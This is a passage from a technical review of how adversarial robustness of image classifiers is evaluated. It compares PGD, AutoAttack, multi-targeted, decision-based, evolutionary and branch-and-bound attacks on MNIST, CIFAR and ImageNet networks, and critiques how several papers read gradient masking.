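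Adding a random step to the training attack does not reliably prevent false robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their random-step attack, it classified more than 90 per cent of the digits correctly under that attack but only 18.0 per cent under 20 steps of PGD. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) examined a later one-step method that had rivalled PGD training. The method worked only with particular step sizes and was sensitive to the network's architecture. In that paper's experiments, it often masked the network's gradients and provided no robustness against attacks that don't use gradients.

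### Logit pairing before and after a longer search

A network can look robust because its gradient is faulty at the picture itself. A defence can also leave some usable gradients but make the loss surface so bumpy that a short search seldom gets past the bumps. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed penalising the difference between a network's scores for a picture and for its attacked version. It claimed 27.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5 per cent for ordinary adversarial training.

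Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network and reduced its accuracy to 0.6 per cent. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the accuracy considerably, and the final attack ran for up to 1,000 steps. The defence's designers replied that the accuracy they had reported came from other networks, which they had not released. The two accuracies therefore come from different networks, so the stronger attack may not explain all of the difference between them.

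Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran weak and strong attacks on the same networks in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They included two methods from the original proposal that need less computation. Clean logit pairing pulls the scores of different unaltered pictures together, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. For each dataset, they started with a standard PGD attack, then searched for a better step size and number of steps, and then added random restarts, 10,000 for MNIST and 100 for the other datasets. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 pictures, at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for the rest.

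| Dataset and training | Standard PGD | Better steps | Better steps and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
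| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing (released network) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the weak attack even ranks the methods in the wrong order. Logit squeezing keeps 27.0 per cent accuracy under standard PGD, against 16.0 per cent for adversarial training, but only 1.7 per cent under the strongest attack, against 6.7 per cent. On MNIST, however, a network trained with adversarial logit pairing on unaltered pictures kept 88.9 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack, about as much as with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether such gains are real or come from a distorted loss surface.

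The better MNIST attack used steps of 50/255, about twenty times as long as the standard ones. A step of that length can jump over a bump that would stop a shorter one. Restarts helped by giving the attack more chances to find a rare starting point that leads to a high loss. Mosbach and colleagues attacked single digits from 10,000 starting points each and plotted the final losses. On some digits, only a few starts reached a loss above 2.3. Above that level, the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the nine other classes must score higher. If each start has a 1 in 3,000 chance of reaching such a loss, a single run almost always fails, but at least one of 10,000 runs succeeds about 96 per cent of the time.

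Restarts are useful when the gradient is misleading in some places but reliable in others, and the reliable places fill a reasonable share of the perturbation budget. They cannot provide a useful gradient for thermometer encoding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, or remove the noise from a defence that changes at random between steps. No feasible number of restarts would help in the 3,072-dimensional version of the two-score example. For the ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues, more steps were enough, because the search was still making progress when the standard attack stopped.

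### What the warning signs can show

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that masking has spoilt an evaluation. Most of them compare two attacks, one of which should always do at least as well as the other. An iterative attack can do everything that a one-step attack can, so if it finds fewer errors, it has probably become stuck. Similarly, a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. The thermometer encoding paper reported such a result but did not attribute it to masking. Examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack left it at 80. Random sampling, even with 100,000 samples or more, should not find adversarial examples when a gradient-based attack finds none.

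The remaining signs concern the perturbation budget. With an unlimited budget, no network can do better than guessing, so a higher accuracy means the search has failed. The attack's success rate should also rise clearly as the budget grows. A failure to rise is weaker evidence than the other signs, because a network may really have few decision boundaries between two particular distances.

When a second attack does better than the first, the cause may be poor settings in the first attack rather than masked gradients. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the gradient-free attack SPSA left 92.9 per cent of the digits correctly classified, compared with 95.2 for standard PGD. PGD with better steps reached 92.7 without any special remedy, so the standard settings had been poor. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, the comparison showed that standard PGD had overestimated robustness,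 but greatly understated by how much. SPSA left 54.1 per cent correctly classified, compared with 70.6 for standard PGD, but the final figure was 5.0.

An evaluation can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Take the single-class reading of the two-score example in 3,072 dimensions, with a budget of 0.7. A successful perturbation of size 0.5 exists, but the attack misses it even with more steps and restarts. Random sampling also finds nothing, and a black-box attack that estimates the gradient moves in the same wrong direction. The original attack succeeds when the budget is raised to 1. The checks detect searches that optimise poorly, so they miss one that optimises well in the wrong basin.

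### Can the course of an attack reveal more?

The loss at each step of an attack gives some information that the final accuracy does not. If the loss never moves, that suggests a missing gradient, and if it is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. A loss that rises and then levels off is harder to interpret, because the attack may have reached either a poor local optimum or the best one.

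In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether such curves can be used to distinguish strong networks from weak ones. The networks were small convolutional classifiers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format as MNIST. One was trained normally, and two were trained against PGD at L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy using 20 steps and three restarts.

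| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded the whole path of a single PGD run for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss curves of the two PGD-trained networks were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small difference with the 60-percentage-point gap in robust accuracy and concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness. But that gap occurs at a budget of 0.2, while the curves come from attacks at 0.1. At 0.1 the two networks differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are expected. The conclusion may well be right, but this comparison does not establish it.

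The abstract also describes the gradient directions of the two networks as similar, but the paper's measurements contradict this. The cosine between successive gradients at the first step averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was more robust despite its less steady gradients. This is some evidence against treating unsteady gradients as proof of masking, or steady ones as proof of robustness, but PGD was the only attack used, and another might lower the 68.24 per cent.

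According to Durgule, the number of steps before the label changes separates the networks best. The ordinary network mostly failed after one step. Failures were scattered over many steps for the network trained at 0.1, and many pictures survived all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. This measure partly duplicates robust accuracy, which counts the pictures that survive to the end. It also reflects how fast the search goes, which need not be related to distance. Engstrom and colleagues found that attacks took more steps on a network trained with adversarial logit pairing than on an ordinary one. Steps to failure would have made this defence look like an improvement, even though both networks had roughly zero accuracy at the full budget.

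### Classifiers trained by trial and reward

A claim from 2026 shows how much apparent robustness depends on the choice of test. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network draws a label at random according to its own probabilities and gets a reward if the label is right. Half of the time, the procedure instead picks any label with equal chance. The table compares a six-layer network trained this way with one trained normally, on CIFAR-10.

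| Attack | Normal training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Examples made on the normal network, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |

The third row shows that the search often failed at the large L2 budget. Examples made on the normal network reduce the other network's accuracy to 8.29 per cent, so at least nine pictures in ten have a misclassified image within that distance. PGD on the network itself failed to find one for about half of those pictures. Zou and colleagues also conclude that this training makes the search harder but leaves the misclassified regions in place. Under L-infinity, the two networks differ by at most four points at each of the four budgets tested, which gives no reason to think that the boundary has moved much.

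Other figures in the paper also suggest a failed search. As the L2 budget rises from 0.5 to 2.0, the reinforcement-trained network loses only 2.1 points under PGD. At a very large budget of 7.0, which allows an average change of about 32 of the 255 brightness steps at every value, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and no defence still kept an accuracy of 46.08 per cent. Another failure of PGD seems a far more likely cause than the one Zou and colleagues give, which is that deeper networks have smoother representations. If PGD did fail there, part of the paper's baseline is unreliable.

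The paper attributes the failure to gradients that are short and keep changing direction. Short gradients cannot be the whole reason, because the L2 attack scales each step to a length of 0.3 regardless of the gradient's length. The changes of direction are a better explanation. The cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 on the normal network and about −0.2 on the other, where successive steps partly cancelled, as they do when a search jumps back and forth across a narrow ridge. Shorter steps might avoid this, but the paper reports no tests with other step sizes.

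Auto-PGD adjusts its step size. Under AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD, the reinforcement-trained network kept 16.71 per cent accuracy and the normal one 15.42 per cent. Zou and colleagues attribute this near-tie to the stronger search, but a change of norm could explain it equally well. The paper gives AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 without naming the norm, and the AutoAttack results are close to those of plain PGD under L-infinity at 8/255.

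The paper makes a stronger claim for networks that combine reinforcement learning with adversarial training. Under Auto-PGD, the combination kept 36.27 per cent accuracy, compared with 24.87 for adversarial training alone, and it stayed ahead under L-infinity PGD and after a further attack that uses only the outputs. A larger minimal perturbation is therefore plausible. But this network also masks its gradients, since under the L2 budget of 7.0 its accuracy was 48.63 per cent against direct PGD and 22.56 against transferred examples. It was also trained for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, and so on many more attacked pictures, which means the reward scheme may not be the reason for the improvement. Zou and colleagues don't report results for examples transferred within the L-infinity budget or for a complete verifier run on a smaller copy, either of which would better test whether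 the boundary has moved.

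## What do wider searches gain, and at what cost?

PGD uses only the slope at its current point. In the two-score example it ends at (0.7, 0) and fails, although a perturbation of length 0.5 would succeed. A wider search also uses something else, such as a better starting point, a list of the rival classes or a misclassified image found elsewhere. This takes computation that the attacker could have used for more PGD steps, so a fair comparison gives both attacks the same amount.

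### Starts that differ in their scores

Random restarts are the easiest way to widen a search. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* recommends tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts. When computation is limited, more restarts can weaken an attack, as Auto-PGD's L1 scores in AttackBench showed.

Random starts also add little variety, because random pixel noise barely changes the network's output. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that the class scores of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at two uniformly random starts were only 0.38 apart on average.

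Tashiro and colleagues proposed output diversified sampling, which spreads the starting points in the space of scores. For each restart, the attacker gives every class a new random weight between −1 and 1, takes two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the scores, and begins the ordinary attack from there. The scores of these starting points were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.43 after two ordinary PGD steps. A diversifying step takes about as long as a PGD step, so Tashiro and colleagues dropped two PGD steps from each run to keep the running time equal.

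With 20 restarts, the new starts lowered robust accuracy from 46.06 to 44.45 per cent on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and from 43.5 to 42.3 per cent on an ImageNet network. On MNIST the drop was only a tenth of a percentage point. The Carlini–Wagner attack also found smaller perturbations from these starts. With the best of ten restarts for each image, their average L2 norm fell from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet and from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10.

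The method works in the two-score example if the scores a − 1 and 4b − 2 belong to two rival classes and the correct class's score is constant. The weighted sum then has the gradient (w₁, 4w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the random weights. A start moved in this direction to the edge of the L2 budget of 0.7 lands in the better basin about 48 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of pixels. A uniformly random start in 3,072 dimensions has a chance of about one in 10⁸⁷.

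If both scores are parts of a single rival class's score, the advantage disappears. At the original image, the gradient of any weighted sum then points along the first direction, so every start is at (0.7, 0) or (−0.7, 0). The rectified unit is off at both points, and PGD ends at (0.7, 0) from either. Diversified starts spread the search among classes with different gradients, but they cannot reveal a steep region that has no effect on the slopes at the original image.

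### One search for each class

Multi-targeted PGD picks a new wrong class at each restart and maximises that class's score minus the correct class's. The total number of restarts can stay the same, divided among the classes. The table compares this attack with others on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Steps × restarts | Robust accuracy |
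|---|---|---|
| PGD, random starts | 20 × 20 | 46.06% |
| PGD, output-diversified starts | 20 × 20 | 44.45% |
| PGD, random starts, tuned | 1,000 × 180 | 44.51% |
| Multi-targeted PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 44.03% |
| PGD, output-diversified starts, tuned | 150 × 20 | 44.00% |

With the same amount of computation, multi-targeted PGD, which searches class by class, lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point more than tuned PGD. Diversified starts did as well with a sixtieth of the steps. On the corresponding MNIST network, multi-targeted PGD was slightly worse than tuned PGD for the same computation, leaving 88.36 per cent of the digits correctly classified instead of 88.21.

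The gain can be much larger on other networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares Auto-PGD using five untargeted restarts with Auto-PGD using one targeted search for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted searches did better on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points. They used nearly twice as many steps, which may partly explain the smaller gains. On MNIST, the targeted searches did worse on six of nine networks.

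Class-by-class search provably finds the optimum when scores are linear. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* extends the reasoning to deep networks if the score lists that the attacker can reach within the budget form a convex set. Convexity does not guarantee success, however. In the single-class reading of the two-score example, the reachable scores fill an interval, which is convex, yet the search for that class still stops at a score of −0.3.

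### Choosing which classes to attack

ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for every picture, so a 100-step search for each would take 99,900 steps. Attackers usually try only the few classes with the highest scores. Melamed and colleagues point out that a high-scoring class may have a distant boundary, so their attack, MALT, ranks classes by estimated distance instead. It estimates this distance for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes by dividing each one's score gap to the correct class by the length of that gap's gradient. It then runs targeted Auto-PGD on the nine classes with the smallest estimates.

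In the two-score example, ranking by score puts a − 1 first, because its gap is 1 and the other score's is 2. MALT divides these gaps by the gradient lengths, 1 and 4, and gets 1 and 0.5. It therefore starts with the class whose gap is 2, which has the nearer boundary. An attacker who can run both searches would find this boundary anyway, so the ranking matters only when there are more classes than searches.

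MALT needs 1,900 forward and backward passes per picture, including 100 for the ranking. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, needs 9,727. In timed tests, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Many CIFAR-100 pictures are misclassified early, so AutoAttack can skip its later stages for them.

MALT lowered robust accuracy only slightly further than AutoAttack did. The difference was 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points on five robust ImageNet networks, or one to three images in a test set of 5,000, and 0 to 0.07 points on four CIFAR-100 networks. In two ImageNet examples, MALT succeeded with target classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by score, too low for AutoAttack's targeted searches to include.

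The ranking is exact only for linear scores and L2 distances, but these tests used L-infinity budgets. For a linear score under L-infinity, the distance is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Suppose two classes both have a gap of 1, with gradients (1, 1) and (1.5, 0). The second boundary is nearer under L2 (0.67 compared with 0.71), but the first is nearer under L-infinity (0.5 compared with 0.67). MALT also computes its ranking only once, at the original image, so it doesn't account for slopes that increase later. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the top 100 gave the same robust accuracy on the one network that Melamed and colleagues tested this way.

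### An ensemble with different weaknesses

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for every new defence. Its main component, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the allowed set before smaller steps refine the result.

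AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with a targeted version of a new loss. The untargeted form of this loss is

−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the correct class's score, the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves it unchanged, so large scores cannot make its gradient vanish as they can with cross-entropy. The other two components are the boundary attack that Croce and Hein had published in 2019, here with nine target classes, and Square Attack. Square Attack changes the picture at random, keeps changes that help and never uses a gradient. It may query the network 5,000 times.

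With the same number of steps, the new loss lowered robust accuracy more than the new step rule did. When the attacks used cross-entropy, average robust accuracy across 43 networks was 54.84 per cent under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00 per cent under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD with the new loss lowered it to 48.53 per cent.

Croce and Hein then ran the whole ensemble on 49 networks from published defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network, where it came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower than reported for 13 networks, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the networks under the individual attacks and the ensemble. It identifies two of the 2020 defences by their accuracy on unaltered pictures.

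| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | Boundary attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2020 defence (93.52%) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
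| CIFAR-10, 2020 defence (79.28%) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

No single component is reliable on its own. Cross-entropy fails almost completely on the third network, and the boundary attack finds no adversarial examples on the fourth. Random search does better than every gradient method on the fourth network, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. The same sign is less worrying on the adversarially trained MNIST network, because tuned PGD with many restarts reaches 88.21 per cent there.

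AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it can miss images that a stronger attack would get misclassified. The designers of one MNIST network had proved that at least 93.32 per cent of the digits were safe. AutoAttack failed on 93.96 per cent, so it missed at most 0.64 per cent. Most of the other networks had no such proof. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

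### Changing the loss during a run

An attacker can also change the loss during a run instead of adding runs. Antoniou and colleagues alternated cross-entropy with a second loss in a single PGD run. Compared with single-loss PGD, this lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points when the second loss was the margin loss and 1.39 points when it was Croce and Hein's loss. The second loss can still move the search when the first has levelled off, because the two rarely have the same local optima.

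*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a fixed sequence of stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Each later stage starts where the previous one ended and is meant to widen the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one. It does this partly by lowering another class's probability, first the second-largest, then the third-largest, and so on, so that less of the total probability goes to the other wrong classes. A run of 500 steps consists of four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage.

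SDM addresses a known fault of cross-entropy loss, which can be high even when the classifier still predicts the correct label. On 190 CIFAR-10 images, a budget-limited Carlini–Wagner attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 but PGD did not, although PGD reached a higher average loss on them. SDM failed on only 20 of these images.

The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-34 misclassified at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. MART, HAT and LOAT are later variants of adversarial training. The first four attacks used 500 steps each, which Auto-PGD split across ten restarts.

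| Training | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Auto-PGD | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% | 58.70% |
| MART | 48.47% | 53.70% | 49.37% | 54.43% | 55.10% |
| HAT | 46.91% | 50.63% | 47.66% | 52.92% | 53.24% |
| LOAT | 45.10% | 49.28% | 45.96% | 51.04% | 51.39% |

Liu and colleagues stress SDM's average lead of 4.23 points over Auto-PGD. Much of this lead comes from the weakness of cross-entropy on the last three networks, where the Carlini–Wagner attack also beats Auto-PGD comfortably. Against the best of the three older attacks on each network, SDM's lead averages about 1.6 points, which is still a useful gain for the same amount of computation.

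SDM found 0.25 points fewer errors than AutoAttack across these four networks and four more for CIFAR-100, using 15 to 20 per cent as much computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the error by 0.41 points on average, so the original AutoAttack had missed at least that many errors.

SDM did not do best at every budget tested, although the paper states that it did. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD caused an error rate of 92.93 per cent and SDM 92.63, and Auto-PGD was also ahead at most of the larger L2 budgets. Liu and colleagues chose the division into cycles and stages by trial on some of the networks and datasets used in the main results, and they acknowledge that a new architecture may need different settings. The choice of division changed the average success rate by about 3.4 points for 10-step runs, but by less than 0.2 points for runs of 20 or 50 steps.

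### Starting on the wrong side of the boundary

Decision-based attacks start from an image the network already mislabels and bring it closer to the original. The Boundary Attack begins with a large perturbation, often heavy noise, then walks randomly along the decision boundary, keeping moves that shrink the perturbation without restoring the right label. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's gradient by testing random changes near it and uses binary search to return to the boundary after each step.

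These attacks get information from their starting point that PGD lacks at the original picture. In the two-score example, suppose an attacker moves away from the original in a random direction until the label changes, then follows the boundary back. Without pixel limits, about 57 per cent of the directions that reach a boundary meet the nearer one first, at b = 0.5, and from there the search ends at (0, 0.5). This share is the same in two dimensions as in 3,072, and doesn't change when both scores belong to one class.

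The result depends on the misclassified region being large. Both boundaries in the example extend without limit, so a long random line easily meets them. If the nearest errors instead filled a ball of radius 0.1 centred 0.5 from the picture, fewer than one random direction in 10²⁰⁰⁰ would pass through it. The other 43 per cent of successful starts in the example end at (1, 0), where no small move along the boundary helps. From there, an attacker can only make a large jump or start again from another misclassified picture.

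Better directions can make the search more efficient. Tashiro and colleagues computed output-diversified directions on substitute networks, whose gradients they could access, and used them in the Boundary Attack on ImageNet. The median perturbation was about a third as large as with HopSkipJump. The same directions reduced the number of queries needed by SimBA, a score-based attack, by a factor of two to three. The substitutes had to be good, since directions from networks with random weights did not produce varied scores on the target. These comparisons count only queries to the target, not gradient computations on the substitutes, so they do not show a gain at equal total computation.

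### Populations of perturbations

Evolutionary methods keep many candidate perturbations, combine or alter them, and retain the better ones. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) tested seven such methods, including a classical evolutionary algorithm and four versions of differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Each method used a population of 500 candidates and ran for up to 500 rounds, for a maximum of 250,000 evaluations per run. The objective rewarded a high loss and penalised the squared length of the perturbation. The table gives the range of success rates across the seven methods with a light penalty (a weight of 0.1).

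| Largest change per value | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0–4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 26–61% | 50–90% |
| 0.2 | 53–97% | 85–100% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of 77 CIFAR-10 and 20 ImageNet images, so small differences between methods mean little. The failure at a limit of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, is still clear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that 20 steps of PGD at 4/255 reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.2 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the PGD limit was about 1.6 times as large and the networks were different. The closest gradient-based result on ImageNet is for a network trained to resist attacks. Targeted Auto-PGD at 4/255 still reduced that network's accuracy from 63.4 to 27.7 per cent.

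Square Attack also works without gradients, yet with only 5,000 queries it reduced the accuracy of the same robust ImageNet network to 46.8 per cent, so a lack of gradients does not fully explain the poor results. Zarzecki and Arabas used a software library's default settings and suggest tuning as a next step, which might narrow the gap.

Their figures also suggest that the population-based attacks often did very little searching. With no penalty on length, every success on CIFAR-10 was already present when successes were first counted, so the random starting population probably contained it. With the light penalty, later rounds raised the evolutionary algorithm's success rate at 0.1 from 25 to 61 per cent. Yet its successful perturbations had a root-mean-square size of 0.057 per value, almost exactly that of uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. Their L2 length was about 3.2, roughly thirty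 times the median of 0.10 that the improved DeepFool attack needed on another CIFAR-10 network.

The literature calls such methods global optimisers because they can leave one basin for another, but they do not necessarily reach the global optimum. All seven methods used the same objective on the same pictures, yet their success rates on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.2 ranged from 53 to 97 per cent. The rates would have been equal if every method had reached the global optimum for every picture.

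Zarzecki and Arabas also argue that the attack problem has many local optima, based on results from a randomised greedy search. The search repeatedly raises a randomly chosen pixel value by a fixed step, keeping the change if the objective does not fall, until the label changes. It then reduces each altered value in turn as far as it can while the label stays wrong. Different random seeds gave different perturbations of varying quality, and Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that these are separate local optima.

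Different results from different seeds do not prove that a problem has several local optima, because a search that reduces one value at a time can stop at points that are not local optima. Suppose an attack changes two input values by a and b, and succeeds when a + b − 1 reaches 0. The boundary is a straight line, so the only L2 optimum is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71. With steps of 0.1, one seed may end at (0.7, 0.3) and another at (0.4, 0.6). The search stops at these points because it cannot reduce either value alone without restoring the correct label. But changing both values together, from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4), shortens the perturbation and keeps the label wrong.

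Exact verification exposed large errors in some attacks, which suggests that deep networks probably have many local optima. A better test would be to run a gradient-based boundary search from each point where the greedy search ended. If these runs all reached the same perturbation, the differences would have come from the greedy search. If they reached different perturbations, the claim that there are many local optima would have much better support.

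### Splitting on the rectified units

A white-box attacker can use the structure of a ReLU network to search the allowed perturbations systematically, using branch and bound. The attacker picks a ReLU that could be on or off within the perturbation budget and treats the two cases as separate problems. If a bound shows that no perturbation in a case can succeed, the attacker discards that case. Otherwise, the attacker splits it again on another ReLU.

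Searching separately with the rectified unit off and on solves the single-class version of the two-score example, where diversified starts and class-by-class searches both fail. With the unit off, the score is a − 1, which cannot exceed −0.3 within a budget of 0.7, so the attacker discards this case. With the unit on, the score is 4b − 2, and its gradient leads to (0, 0.7), where the score is 0.8 and the unit is on, as assumed. The attacker finds this steep region by assuming the unit is on, since the gradient at the original image does not reveal it.

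Complete verifiers split networks into cases in the same way, but they have to settle every case. An attack can try the most promising cases first and stop when it finds a misclassified picture or runs out of time, though it then proves nothing about the cases it has not examined.

A wider search could improve greatly on PGD on some networks. On the MNIST network of Tjeng and colleagues, for example, PGD missed 43 per cent of the vulnerable digits at a budget of 0.4. But the computation required rises steeply with the number of units that can switch. On networks like the adversarially trained teacher networks of Melis and colleagues, on which a modern verifier failed, a systematic attack has to leave most cases unexamined, so its success depends on how well it chooses which units to split first.
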